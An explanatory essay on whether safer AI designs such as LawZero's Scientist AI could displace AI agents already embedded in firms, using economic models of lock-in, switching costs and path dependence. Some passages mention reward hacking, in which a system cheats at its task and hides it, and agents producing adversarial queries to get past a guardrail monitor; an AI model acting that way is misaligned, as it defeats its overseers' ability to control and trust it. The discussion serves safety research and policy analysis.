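# Technological lock-in and whether safer AI designs that arrive late could displace entrenched agents

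## Agents already in use and the safer designs meant to replace them

Technological lock-in is a state in which people and organisations keep choosing an established technology although a better one exists, because switching would take more money or effort than any one of them will accept. This matters for artificial intelligence because companies are building AI agents into their daily work while researchers are still developing designs they expect to be safer. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. The best known of the safer designs is Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025.

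A safer design may become usable only after agents have spread widely. By then, firms will have spent money, moved staff and signed contracts around the agents they already use, so a new design would need more than its own merits to be adopted. Nobody has yet seen this happen, so it is unclear how strongly those commitments would keep firms from switching.

### Answering and acting

A hypothetical building-supplies wholesaler receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month. With a chatbot, a clerk pastes in an invoice, asks whether it matches the purchase order, decides whether to believe the answer, enters the figures and releases the money. An agent does the clerk's part as well. It opens the mailbox, looks up the order, writes to the supplier about a missing pallet and schedules the payment. For most invoices, nobody checks these steps. Both systems can use the same language model, but the agent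 also has a goal and permission to act on it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the paper that proposed Scientist AI, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) split agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, such as a chess program's preference for winning. A classifier that simply fits its data has no such preference unless its designer arbitrarily counts one class double. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Bengio and colleagues think an AI system needs all three to pose a serious risk of loss of control, so removing any one would remove most of that risk. Scientist AI is designed to keep the intelligence, drop the goals and limit the affordances to computing probabilities.

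Companies have instead developed agents for tasks such as booking flights, writing code and negotiating with other software (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). Goldman recalls Bengio explaining at Davos in 2025 that companies see quick money in agents and that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible".

### What Scientist AI is, and how far it has got

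Scientist AI is at its core a non-agentic predictor, which returns probabilities or explanations and takes no action itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. In the first, software rewrites raw text as statements that are either true or false, separating claims from facts. If a supplier writes in an email that a shipment left on Monday, the data records that "the supplier claimed that the shipment left on Monday". Whether the shipment did leave is a separate, unobserved statement whose probability the system has to estimate. This is meant to make the system explain what people write, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate it.

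In the second stage, the predictor takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs and all the data. In the third stage, surrounding code either releases or withholds the answer.

The safety argument depends on a training rule the team calls consequence-invariance. Training may use only the fixed dataset and the starting beliefs. Nothing that happens after the model gives an answer may be used as a reward, and developers may not choose between saved versions of the model by how well their predictions turned out in use. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) puts this more plainly, saying that the system has no incentive to influence what happens next. It can still forecast the effects of its own answers without preferring one outcome over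 another.

From this and several further assumptions the team derives a bound:

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that score about equally well in training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if one in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that *C* is small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. The conclusion depends on both premises, and LawZero itself presents the work as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, with experiments still to come.

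The argument also deliberately leaves out misuse by people, honest mistakes, adversarial queries and the safety of any agent built on top of the predictor. For the first stage, rewriting text, the team lists requirements but offers no finished algorithm, so a wholesaler could not install the system.

The proposal dates from February 2025, and LawZero launched that June with US$30 million. By August it had raised more than US$35 million, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. LawZero had roughly 40 staff when it announced the safety-case paper on 2 July 2026. That September, Canada and Germany announced funding of "up to" C$300 million, though some press reports omitted the "up to". LawZero (2026) says the money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure.

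In November 2026, Bengio said that LawZero had shifted its programme towards shorter-term goals. He explained in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that the year's incidents with AI agents had made him think things could go wrong sooner. LawZero's shorter-term aim is to show that another way of training avoids reward hacking, in which a system cheats at its task and tries to hide it.

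### Check the agent, replace it, or do without it

"Safer design" covers three quite different products, and they ask very different things of the people who would use them.

The least demanding design is a guardrail, a separate system that estimates the harm of an agent's proposed action and can block it. Suppose the wholesaler's agent proposes to send $40,000 to a bank account the supplier has never used. The guardrail estimates the probability of harm as, say, 2% if the payment goes out and 0.1% if it doesn't. The 2026 design converts each estimate to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, and compares them. The gap here is about 3.0. If the firm has set its threshold at 2, the guardrail blocks the payment and a person reviews it. The firm keeps its agent but accepts some delay and some false alarms.

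Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models, and that the organisation has not decided what its eventual product will be. The guardrail would still have to keep up with frontier models, because Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as capable as the agent it watches, since a cleverer agent could get round it. Their short-term plan is to adapt an existing frontier model, which is quick but gives weaker assurances than training a model from scratch on the new principles. The 2026 proof also does not cover adversarial queries, which an agent might produce to get past a guardrail.

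A guardrail also leaves the existing agent in place, and a good one may entrench it further. According to a RAND Corporation report cited by Patriquin, investment in AI trust and security could pay for itself by spurring adoption. With a guardrail, a wholesaler that was nervous about its agent would have one less reason to give it up.

Of the safer designs, an agent could replace today's agents with the least upheaval, because it would do the same work. The wholesaler would have to test the new agent and reconnect it to its accounts, but could keep its staffing and routines. Bengio described such an agent to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026. It would use the honest predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions accordingly. Bengio says he can reuse the same kind of mathematics to show that such an agent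 is safe. The July paper does not contain that demonstration, and LawZero, which lists agentic extensions as current research, has yet to publish a safety case for such an agent.

The third option is to drop the agent and keep only the predictor. For each of the firm's 2,000 monthly invoices, the predictor would give a probability, say 97%, that the invoice is genuine and matches its order, and a person would then make the payment. This option stays closest to what the proof covers, but the firm loses the labour savings it bought the agent for. The loss is much smaller in research, where the output is a hypothesis and a scientist would run the experiment anyway. Helping scientists was the first use the 2025 proposal listed.

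### Five levels of lock-in

How hard any of these changes would be for the wholesaler depends on what it has become tied to. There are five possibilities, and each tends to be harder to leave than the one before.

| Level | What the wholesaler depends on | What leaving takes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The particular language model that reads the invoices | Changing a setting and rerunning a batch of old invoices as a test |
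| Vendor | The company that hosts the agent and keeps its records | A new contract, a transfer of data and a fresh security review |
| Protocol | The shared standard through which the agent reaches the accounting software and the suppliers' own agents | Rebuilding each connection, and persuading suppliers to do the same |
| Practice of letting AI act | Payment without a human decision on each invoice | Putting a person back into every payment and accepting slower work |
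| Organisation chart | Two supervisors where nine clerks used to work | Hiring and training clerks, and redrawing everyone's duties |

The table shows why a firm can change models every month and still be unable to stop using agents. When a better model appears, the firm replaces only the model and keeps the mailbox, the permissions, the written instructions and the two supervisors. To stop using agents, the wholesaler would need seven clerks it no longer employs, someone who remembers how to settle a disputed delivery, and suppliers willing to wait a week for money that now reaches them in a day. These are switching costs, meaning whatever an existing user must spend, relearn or lose to change technology, and almost none of them arise when the firm only swaps models.

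Brisk competition among models is therefore weak evidence that firms could give up agents. It may even make them less likely to do so, because a firm disappointed with its current model can try another so easily that it never asks whether it wants an agent at all. Easy switching does help a safer agent, since a newcomer that fits the existing slot faces mainly the first two levels, and perhaps the third, whereas a predictor whose advice people carry out faces the fourth and fifth.

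Lock-in here means difficulty in changing tools, but people also use the word for a future in which one set of values, or one ruling group, becomes impossible to dislodge. Bengio worries about both. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control, and that technical safety does not prevent it. Either problem could occur without the other, since firms in a healthy democracy might be unable to give up unsafe agents, and a dictatorship could run on perfectly honest predictors. The remedies also differ. Bengio looks to international agreements to keep power spread out, whereas the wholesaler's difficulties are with staff, contracts and connections.

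### The objection that it comes too late

According to Wiblin, critics of Scientist AI doubt that it would be as technically solid in practice as it is on paper. They also argue that frontier systems are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that the design may arrive too late to matter. An older objection was that people want agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio has responded to that objection with a plan for a safer agent.

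On cost, Bengio replies that LawZero can keep nearly all the data and techniques behind today's frontier models, changing mainly the training objective and the format of the data, and that it can proceed in steps. This is a fair answer to the worry that a safer design would need decades of new research, but it does less to address the cost of computing. According to the same interview, a true frontier-scale model would take billions of dollars, far more than the Canadian and German money combined. Bengio told The Guardian at the launch that he aimed to demonstrate the method and then convince donors, governments or AI labs to pay for full scale, remarks that TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* repeats.

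Bengio does not guarantee that a safer design will be ready in time. He argues that putting all the money into patching current systems would be foolish when the stakes are so high and it is so unclear what will work, and that even a 1% chance of disaster justifies trying several approaches. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it has no bearing on whether firms would adopt the result. Bengio's own estimates have also become more pressing. In January 2026 he told Goldman that he was increasingly confident the work could be done in "a reasonable number of years", but by November he was reorganising the programme to have an effect sooner.

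Developers also face lock-in. Wiblin suggested to Bengio that the leading companies would already be investing heavily in Scientist AI if it were really the more capable design. Bengio replied that they did not yet understand it because he had not published the mathematics, which he has since done, and that fierce competition keeps them focused on small changes to their current methods. A leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to a different method would fall behind if that method failed. Wiblin suggested that a company already behind might be more willing to take the risk, because success could put it ahead of its rivals. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a company that might try it.

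## Economic models of lock-in and of escape from it

Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled the problem a company faces when it won't change its methods until its rivals do. They mostly had typewriters, railways and video recorders in mind. Their models describe how a better technology that arrives late can fail, and what would have to change for it to succeed.

### How chance can settle a market

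In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), W. Brian Arthur asked what happens when two new technologies compete to replace an obsolete one and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. It can come from experience, as when engineers improve an aircraft by learning from its flights, or from a network effect, where part of a product's value comes from other people using it or something compatible. Arthur published a second version in 1989, which economists still cite widely.

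In the model, adopters come to the market one at a time, in random order. Each must choose immediately because its old machine has worn out, and it keeps what it chooses. Half, the R-types, prefer technology A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Puffert, an economic historian at the University of Warwick, gives the following illustrative payoffs, adapted from the 1989 article. In them, *n*(A) and *n*(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters of each technology.

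| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.1 × *n*(A) | 8 + 0.1 × *n*(B) |
| S-type | 8 + 0.1 × *n*(A) | 10 + 0.1 × *n*(B) |

At the start, R-types take A and S-types take B, so each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Suppose more R-types happen to arrive, and A reaches 80 adopters while B has 59. The next S-type would get 16 from A and 15.9 from B, so it takes A even though it would otherwise prefer B. Its choice makes A slightly better still for the next S-type, so nobody chooses B again.

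The tipping point is a lead of 20, which is the S-types' preference for B (2) divided by what each adopter adds (0.1). A lead of more than 20 for B would win over the R-types in the same way. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical treatment of the 1989 version, these limits are absorbing barriers, meaning the process cannot return after crossing one. A coin-toss walk between two such barriers always reaches one eventually. With these payoffs it takes about 400 adoptions on average, and A and B are equally likely to win. If the S-types' preference were 3 instead of 2, they would keep choosing B until A led by 30, while R-types would still choose A only until B led by 20. B would then win about 60% of the time.

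The technology that wins can also be worse for everybody. Puffert reproduces a case from the 1989 article in which all adopters are alike. Technology A yields a return of 10 to its first user and 1 more for every ten users. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten users. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 90 adoptions A yields 19, but B would have yielded 31 if the same people had chosen it.

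Under increasing returns, a government subsidy to the losing technology has no effect in Arthur's model unless it is large enough to drive out the winner. The subsidy needed grows with the winner's lead. When A leads by 21, a payment of 0.2 is enough to win back an S-type, but when A leads by 200 it takes more than 18. Arthur therefore advises governments to act at the outset if they know which technology they want. He adds that they often won't know, because the eventual returns to a young technology are hard to judge.

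Arthur thought the most common real case differed slightly from his model. People adopt a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. His examples include the narrow gauge of British railways and the programming language FORTRAN. He suggested treating such a case as a run of R-types followed by an endless line of S-types. With the payoffs above, a run of only 21 R-types would lead every later S-type to choose the R-types' technology. Firms that bought AI agents to cut costs, followed by firms that cared more about safety, would fit this pattern.

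Arthur's model assumes that adopters cannot wait and do not consider what others will do later, and that nobody owns or promotes either technology. If payoffs level off as the benefits of experience run out, both technologies can survive. Arthur wrote that it remained to be shown whether his results applied to any part of the actual economy. Firms choosing AI agents can delay a purchase and guess what their rivals will buy, so a model in which adopters look ahead describes them better.

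### Looking ahead, and waiting for others

In 1985, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modeled how firms decide whether to switch to a new standard. Suppose two firms would both gain from switching, but only if both switch, and each knows this about the other. The firm that decides first can safely switch because it knows the other will then want to follow. The same reasoning, worked backwards from the last firm to the first, covers any number of firms. So when firms have full information and identical preferences, their industry does not get trapped in an inferior standard.

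In *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006), a survey of the field, Farrell and the economist Paul Klemperer find this argument convincing for two groups of adopters but much less convincing for many. In a line of 1,000 firms, the first would have to trust the other 999 to see what it had done, share its preferences and reason correctly about everyone behind them.

Farrell and Saloner also showed in 1985 that the result can fail when firms don't know one another's preferences. A firm that moderately likes the new standard may be willing to follow but not to lead. If every firm is like that, none switches, although all would gain. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia, meaning that users stay with the old technology when switching would bring larger benefits overall. Talking can help firms that agree, but Farrell and Klemperer note that it may not solve the problem when preferences are uncertain.

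Their 1986 model added an installed base, the users and equipment already committed to a technology. New users arrive over time, and at some date a better but incompatible technology appears. The first people to choose it have few others to work with until more arrive, so they bear most of the disadvantages of a change that largely benefits later users. This too can produce excess inertia. The model also allows the opposite, excess momentum, because newcomers who choose the new technology leave existing users with a network that has stopped growing and have no reason to take that loss into account. A quick change can therefore do more harm than good, so a slow one is not necessarily too slow.

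Even a small reluctance to go first can stop a change that everyone wants. Farrell and Klemperer describe a 2006 model by Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz in which each firm picks a target date for switching but cannot control the exact day. Suppose two firms would each accept at most a 40% chance of being first. The two chances must add up to 100%, so at least one firm is above its limit and postpones its date slightly. The other firm is then more likely to be first, so it postpones too, and they never switch.

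Announcing a product early can help a latecomer in this situation. If users know that something better is six months away, some will put off buying, which slows the growth of the incumbent's base. Those who waited can then adopt the new product at about the same time, so none of them goes long without other users. Farrell and Saloner found that an announcement could decide whether a new technology took over, though not always for the better, since it can also cause excess momentum.

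There is some evidence that announcing a product early can delay adoption of a rival. Farrell and Klemperer cite research which found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival video disc format, delayed the adoption of DVDs. DIVX soon failed, so customers gained nothing by waiting. A sensible buyer will therefore want a release date and some proof that the product exists before agreeing to wait. LawZero cannot offer either yet, so firms have little reason to postpone buying an agent.

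### Leaving a supplier

Switching costs can keep a firm with its supplier even when the product's value to the firm doesn't depend on who else uses it. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish the cost of learning a new system, which a customer incurs only once per system, from the cost of closing one account and opening another, which it incurs with every switch, even back to a former supplier.

In their simplest example, such switching costs do not harm the customer. Suppose it costs any supplier 10 a year to serve a customer, and changing supplier costs the customer 2. In the second year the current supplier can charge just under 12, because switching to a rival that charges 10 would cost the customer 12 in all. Suppliers know that winning a customer brings this extra 2, so they compete for new customers by charging 8 in the first year. The customer pays 20 over the two years, the same as if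 switching were free.

Farrell and Klemperer don't think markets usually work so well. On balance they expect switching costs to raise prices, and these costs can be large even for trivial goods. In one study they cite, American households behaved as if switching brands of breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than a box of any brand. Another study put the cost of moving a Norwegian bank loan at about 4% of the loan. These estimates are rough, since they assume that customers ignore how today's choice will tie them later.

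Switching costs can help a small entrant win customers who have never bought before, because a supplier with many committed customers would rather keep its price high than cut it for everyone to attract new ones. But switching costs also make it much harder to take the incumbent's existing customers. A safer AI design could therefore find its first users among firms that have no agent yet, but this would not displace any agent already in use. If network effects are also strong, even new customers will tend to join the largest network.

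### A latecomer in numbers

Suppose that 1,000 firms, some wholesalers and some suppliers, use AI agents that deal with one another. The existing agent is worth 10 to each firm by itself, and each of its 1,000 users adds 0.01, for a total of 20. These figures are invented and are in thousands of dollars over the life of the system. A safer agent then arrives that is worth 14 by itself and would also gain 0.01 from each user, but it has no users yet.

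A firm buying its first agent would get 20 from the incumbent and 14 from the safer agent, so it picks the incumbent, even though the safer agent is 40% better by itself. If all 1,000 firms used the safer agent, each would get 24. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995) describes this kind of trap in terms of game theory. Staying with the old technology is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by switching alone, but it is not Pareto-efficient, because a different arrangement would make some better off and nobody worse off.

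One way out is a subsidy, which has to exceed 6 for the first firm but can shrink as more firms move. If existing users can switch freely, each move adds 0.01 to the value of the safer agent and takes 0.01 from the incumbent. After about 300 moves the two are equally valuable, and the remaining firms switch without payment. The subsidies would total about 900, while the 1,000 firms would gain 4,000 in total. If existing users stay with the incumbent, the safer agent needs about 600 new customers before it can compete without subsidies, which would then total about 1,800. Gaining that many customers might take months in a fast-growing market but many years in a stagnant one.

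A converter is a device or interface that lets incompatible systems work together. With one, a firm could adopt the safer agent without waiting for a large group to switch, because it could still deal with firms that had the old one. The incumbent's network benefit is 10, so the converter must give access to more than 60% of it to raise the safer agent from 14 to above 20. American regulators relied on compatibility for colour television. They replaced their first standard, whose broadcasts existing black-and-white sets could not show, with a compatible one.

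The remaining way out is for all the firms to move together, which gives each of them 24 compared with 20. This requires no payment, only an agreement that everyone trusts. Laboratory experiments and the record of industry standards committees confirm that such agreements are hard to reach. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The study found longer delays where participants held more patents or had more commercial interests at stake. A very large customer can sometimes get others to move by moving first, since its choice changes what is worthwhile for everyone who deals with it.

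Existing users face a switching cost that new users do not. If that cost is 2 per user, the first subsidy has to exceed 8, and the converter has to provide more than 80% of the incumbent's network benefit. Users still gain by moving together, but the gain is smaller, with a payoff of 22 each compared with 20 for staying.

### When the benefit goes to someone else

So far the firm that buys the safer agent has received all of its value. But safety often benefits other people, such as customers whose records don't leak, or strangers whose computers an agent doesn't break into. Suppose that 5 of the 14 goes to outsiders who pay nothing for it. The buyer then gets only 9, and even if the firms switch together, each gets 19, which is less than the 20 it already has.

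| | Buyer enjoys the full 14 | Outsiders enjoy 5 of the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| New user choosing alone | 14 against 20 | 9 against 20 |
| Existing user moving alone | 12 against 20 | 7 against 20 |
| New user with a perfect converter | 24 against 20 | 19 against 20 |
| All firms together, no switching cost | 24 against 20 | 19 against 20 |
| All firms together, after paying to switch | 22 against 20 | 17 against 20 |

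When outsiders are included, the joint move is as valuable as before, but the firms would be right to refuse it if they considered only their own interests. Neither better coordination nor a perfect converter can help, because the firms prefer the incumbent even when they coordinate perfectly. Farrell and Klemperer's survey deals mainly with gains and losses among buyers and sellers, so most of its remedies address coordination failure and do little about uncompensated harm to people outside the market.

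Liability could supply the missing incentive. If the law made each firm pay for the harm of 5 that its agent did to outsiders, a firm would get 15 by keeping the incumbent and 19 if the firms moved together. But a firm that moved alone would get only 9, a loss of 6, the same as when buyers enjoyed all the benefits of safety. Liability would remove the uncompensated harm but not the coordination problem, so the firms would still need a subsidy, a converter or an agreement.

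A regulation that required every firm to use the safer agent would deal with both problems. Existing users would each lose 3, ending up with 17 instead of 20, and would probably lobby against it. Outsiders would gain 5 for each firm, so the net benefit would be 2 per firm. But if the safety were worth only 2 to outsiders, the rule would do more harm than good. A regulator therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the harm to outsiders, which is difficult to get for accidents that are rare or haven't happened yet.

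### The quarrel over QWERTY

Economists disagree about how often real markets get stuck like this, and they have argued most about the typewriter keyboard. The economic historian Paul David used it in 1985 to illustrate path dependence, his term for the way a present outcome can depend on the order of past events. In his account, as Puffert retells it, the makers designed the QWERTY layout partly to stop the keys jamming on an early machine that soon went out of use. Typing schools and manuals then happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, which led more people to learn it. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s never gained more than a small following, although experiments seemed to show that it was much better.

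Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this story in 1990. They showed that the experiments favouring Dvorak were unreliable, and cited other studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6%. The experiments they trusted implied that retraining QWERTY typists would never recover its cost. They also noted that typists using other keyboards had won well-known speed contests, which made it unlikely that one famous victory had made QWERTY the standard.

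Puffert accepts much of this but thinks it misses David's main point, which was about training. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that manufacturers could have taught typists to use other keyboards, but gave no evidence that any did while QWERTY was becoming the standard. Puffert also cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, who estimates that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives.

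Farrell and Klemperer separate two questions that the QWERTY debate often confuses: whether the market chose well in the nineteenth century, and whether anyone should switch now. Liebowitz and Margolis have a strong case that it's too late to retrain existing typists, but that doesn't show that QWERTY was the right choice when typists were still learning. People learning to type today have nothing to unlearn, yet nearly all of them choose QWERTY. If someone spends a fifth of the working day typing and QWERTY is 5% slower, that choice implies that sharing the common keyboard is worth at least 1% of earnings. So even a network effect that looks weak can keep a standard in place.

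At least one of the old examples of lock-in is disputed, though many accounts still treat them as settled. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* presents QWERTY and the VHS video system as inferior technologies that won. But according to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis produced substantial evidence that VHS's rival, Betamax, was not better for home users.

### Three degrees of path dependence

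In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis sorted path dependence into three degrees. In the first degree, history decides the outcome but nothing is lost. Driving on the left is an example, since driving on the right would have worked equally well. In the second degree, the outcome is worse than some alternative, but people could not have known that at the time, or fixing it would cost more than it is worth. In the third degree, the error could be remedied, because people know of a better outcome and could reach it at a cost below its benefit, but they still don't.

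Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a market failure, and argued that nobody had demonstrated a case of it. They reasoned that a remediable error gives someone a chance to make money by fixing it. In Arthur's example of identical adopters, the owner of technology B could sell it below cost until enough people used it, then raise the price. The owner of the safer agent could likewise spend 900 on subsidies and recover the money from firms that had gained 4,000.

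According to Puffert's summary, David replied in articles of 1997 and 2000 that the idea of third-degree path dependence does not withstand close examination, and that Liebowitz and Margolis had misunderstood the debate. Puffert adds that David and Arthur were mostly interested in cases where people cannot foresee the results of their choices, so the impossibility of remedying such outcomes afterwards is no objection. David had already written in 1987 that a market might settle on one technology too quickly, before anyone knew what the alternatives were worth.

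Both positions are useful at different times. Once a technology is entrenched, a government deciding whether to intervene should ask, as Liebowitz and Margolis do, whether the remedy is worth its cost. Before then, it should also consider second-degree losses, because a mistake that will be too expensive to reverse in ten years may be cheap to avoid today.

The argument from profit also assumes that the people who benefit from a better technology are the ones who buy it, which may not hold for safer AI. If 5 of the 14 goes to outsiders, the owner of the safer agent cannot charge them for it, and the firms would be worse off if they all switched together. No subsidy that the owner could recover from its customers would change that. An inferior technology could then survive indefinitely because no one could profit by replacing it.

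### What would make agent lock-in a remediable error

By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, firms that have adopted AI agents have not yet made a third-degree error, because there is no finished Scientist AI product they could have chosen instead. To show such an error, a critic would need a working alternative that does the same job, or a clear account of what firms would give up by using it. The QWERTY dispute shows that a weak trial can easily make an alternative look better than it is. People who sell neither system should therefore make the comparison, and they should include the cost of retraining staff and rebuilding connections.

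The critic would also have to show that buyers could have known about the advantage when they chose, and that the benefits of a remedy would exceed its costs. Those costs would include reaching an agreement or passing a law, and the damage if the regulator picked the wrong design.

Puffert's best historical candidate for a third-degree case is the small coal wagon that British railways kept using until the middle of the twentieth century. According to research he cites, replacing the wagons and the equipment around them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But the collieries and other owners had a legal right to have their wagons carried or to be compensated, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The change came only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. Puffert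 is still not sure that it counts as third-degree, because nobody has calculated whether changing the ownership and the rules earlier would have been worth the cost.

For AI agents, a critic would need to find the corresponding obstacle to switching. One test is to ask firms whether they would switch to the safer design if their suppliers, customers and rivals all did too. If they would, the obstacle is coordination, and a converter or an industry agreement might be enough. If they still wouldn't, the critic would have to show that people outside those firms suffer harm that the firms don't pay for, and that this harm exceeds what the firms would lose by switching.

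## Models of lock-in applied to AI

Since 2025 several papers have applied these economic ideas to AI and reached opposite predictions. Some predict that agents will lock in the firms that use them, while others predict that agents will make changing software so cheap that firms can leave almost any vendor. The papers are all theoretical, and none calibrates its model to data on firms that switched or tried to, so the numbers below illustrate the arguments but don't measure how strong lock-in is.

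### When firms stop checking

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's payoff to people deciding how much work to hand over to AI. The value of path A to each of its *n* users becomes

*U*(A) = *P*(*n*) / *C* + *r* × *n*

Here *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort needed to get them, and *r* is what each additional user adds by working in the same way. In Arthur's model, *P* was fixed. Hila lets it change with adoption, because uncaught errors can spread and people who stop checking lose the ability to check over time.

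Hila gives no payoff for the alternative, so this example assumes one of the same form, with invented numbers. Each of 1,000 firms uses AI to process a batch of documents. A firm that checks the output gets a quality of 90 for 10 hours of effort, or 9 per hour. A firm that delegates accepts the output unchecked and spends 5 hours. Its quality is 80, or 16 per hour, when hardly any other firm delegates, but falls steadily as more do, reaching 40, or 8 per hour, when all of them delegate. Each firm also gains 0.003 for every firm that works the same way, or 3 if all of them do.

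| | Nearly all other firms check | Nearly all other firms delegate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm checks | 12 | 9 |
| This firm delegates | 16 | 11 |

Each firm gets more by delegating, whatever the others do, so they all delegate and get 11 each, although each would get 12 if they all checked. Hila describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. If only one firm went back to checking, it would drop to 9.

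The trap depends on the coordination gain. Without it, delegation would stop spreading at 875 firms, because beyond that point checking would be the better choice. Hila therefore needs a reason why unchecked work becomes more attractive as others take it up. The paper's reason is that careful users fall behind when most people work faster. The wholesaler, for example, might have suppliers who now expect payment within a day.

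One firm's carelessness must also lower the quality of other firms' results. That is plausible in research and software, where people build on one another's work, but less so for invoices, where a mistake mostly hurts the firm and its supplier. In Hila's equation, quality falls from the first user onwards, whereas the text allows it to rise at first and fall only beyond some threshold. A delayed fall would be harder to guard against, since early users could point to good results.

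Hila doesn't treat the trap as inevitable. A minority who care about accuracy may keep checking, or institutions may require checks and records of where work came from. A safer design could also help by making checks faster. If a non-agentic predictor cut checking from 10 hours to 7.5, a lone checker would get 12, compared with 11 for delegating. Firms would then return to checking until about half of them did. By then, the quality of delegated work would have recovered enough for the rest to keep delegating. Delegation would end altogether only if checking took less than about 6.9 hours.

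### Customers with no credible threat to leave

In Hila's model, users decide how careful to be. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) instead examines how much a vendor spends on safety once its customers would find leaving costly.

The vendor moves first, choosing how open its system is to inspection and how much effort to put into reducing harm. The customer adopts the system if it meets a minimum requirement for openness, then decides how closely to monitor it. If harm follows, the regulator needs evidence from the vendor's openness and the customer's monitoring to penalise the vendor.

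The customer gains from monitoring only if it can use the evidence to obtain a remedy, such as compensation or a repair. Burnat and Davidson assume that a switching cost of *s* divides this recourse by 1 + *s*. At a switching cost of 9, the customer has a tenth of the recourse it would have if leaving were free. The customer therefore monitors less, and the vendor, facing a lower risk of a penalty, does less to prevent harm.

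In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor makes no effort. It is 37% with a switching cost of 9 and 27% with a switching cost of 1. Setting the switching cost to zero in the same equations still leaves the chance of harm at about 21%. Strong enough independent audits that the vendor cannot obstruct reduce it to zero at any switching cost. The vendor's openness stays at the required minimum in all these cases, because more openness would cost money and expose the vendor to more penalties. A buyer who looked only at the paperwork therefore could not tell the safer cases from the more dangerous ones.

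Burnat and Davidson call the example "illustrative rather than calibrated". Their model has only one vendor, and they choose the switching cost themselves, so the model cannot show whether a safer rival would displace the incumbent. It does suggest that audits could reduce harm without anyone switching. That would be good, but it would also remove part of the reason to replace the existing agent.

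### Dependence on the means of making software

A firm that cannot find a suitable replacement might build one. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, argues that AI could create a dependence here too, because a firm can now depend on the AI that produces its software as well as on a finished system or the infrastructure that runs it. Schieferdecker describes this as lock-in moving "one level forward". Suppose the wholesaler's programmers use a coding agent to connect its mailbox to its accounts, and over the years adapt their instructions, tests and project notes to that agent. They could then drop the accounting package, but would struggle to build its successor without that agent.

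The chapter contains no formal model. Its account of switching costs relies on research into cloud computing, where proprietary interfaces and poor portability keep customers with their providers. The comparison may not hold for everything a coding agent uses. Plain-English instructions and tests that any program can run should be fairly easy to transfer. A model trained on a vendor's platform may be much harder to move, and Schieferdecker cites work on AI procurement which found that some such models cannot be separated from it.

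AI developers have a similar problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that they have invested heavily in infrastructure and staff for today's methods, and that switching methods could strand those investments. The paper calls its argument "not decisive", since paradigms have changed many times before. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) gives a reason the problem could grow: AI that makes existing research methods more productive also gives researchers more to lose by abandoning them. Scientist AI would strand less investment than a wholly new method if Bengio is right that LawZero can keep nearly all of today's data and techniques.

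### Why agents might make switching cheap

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect many of these costs to disappear. They argue that AI will take over any work whose success people can measure, including much of the work of switching. To change its payroll system, a firm has to copy records, match fields between databases, test the connections, and run both systems side by side until the new one is stable. Each step has a clear test, such as whether a payment arrived. Catalini and colleagues think agents could do all of this work and drive the cost of switching "toward zero".

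Catalini and colleagues make several exceptions. A vendor may hold data that the customer can't export, and trading partners may refuse to move. An incumbent payroll provider would keep some advantage because it has an established record of tax filings and accepts liability for errors. They think agreement among people is the hardest thing to reproduce. Anyone can copy Bitcoin's code, for example, but the copies have stayed marginal because people agree on which ledger counts.

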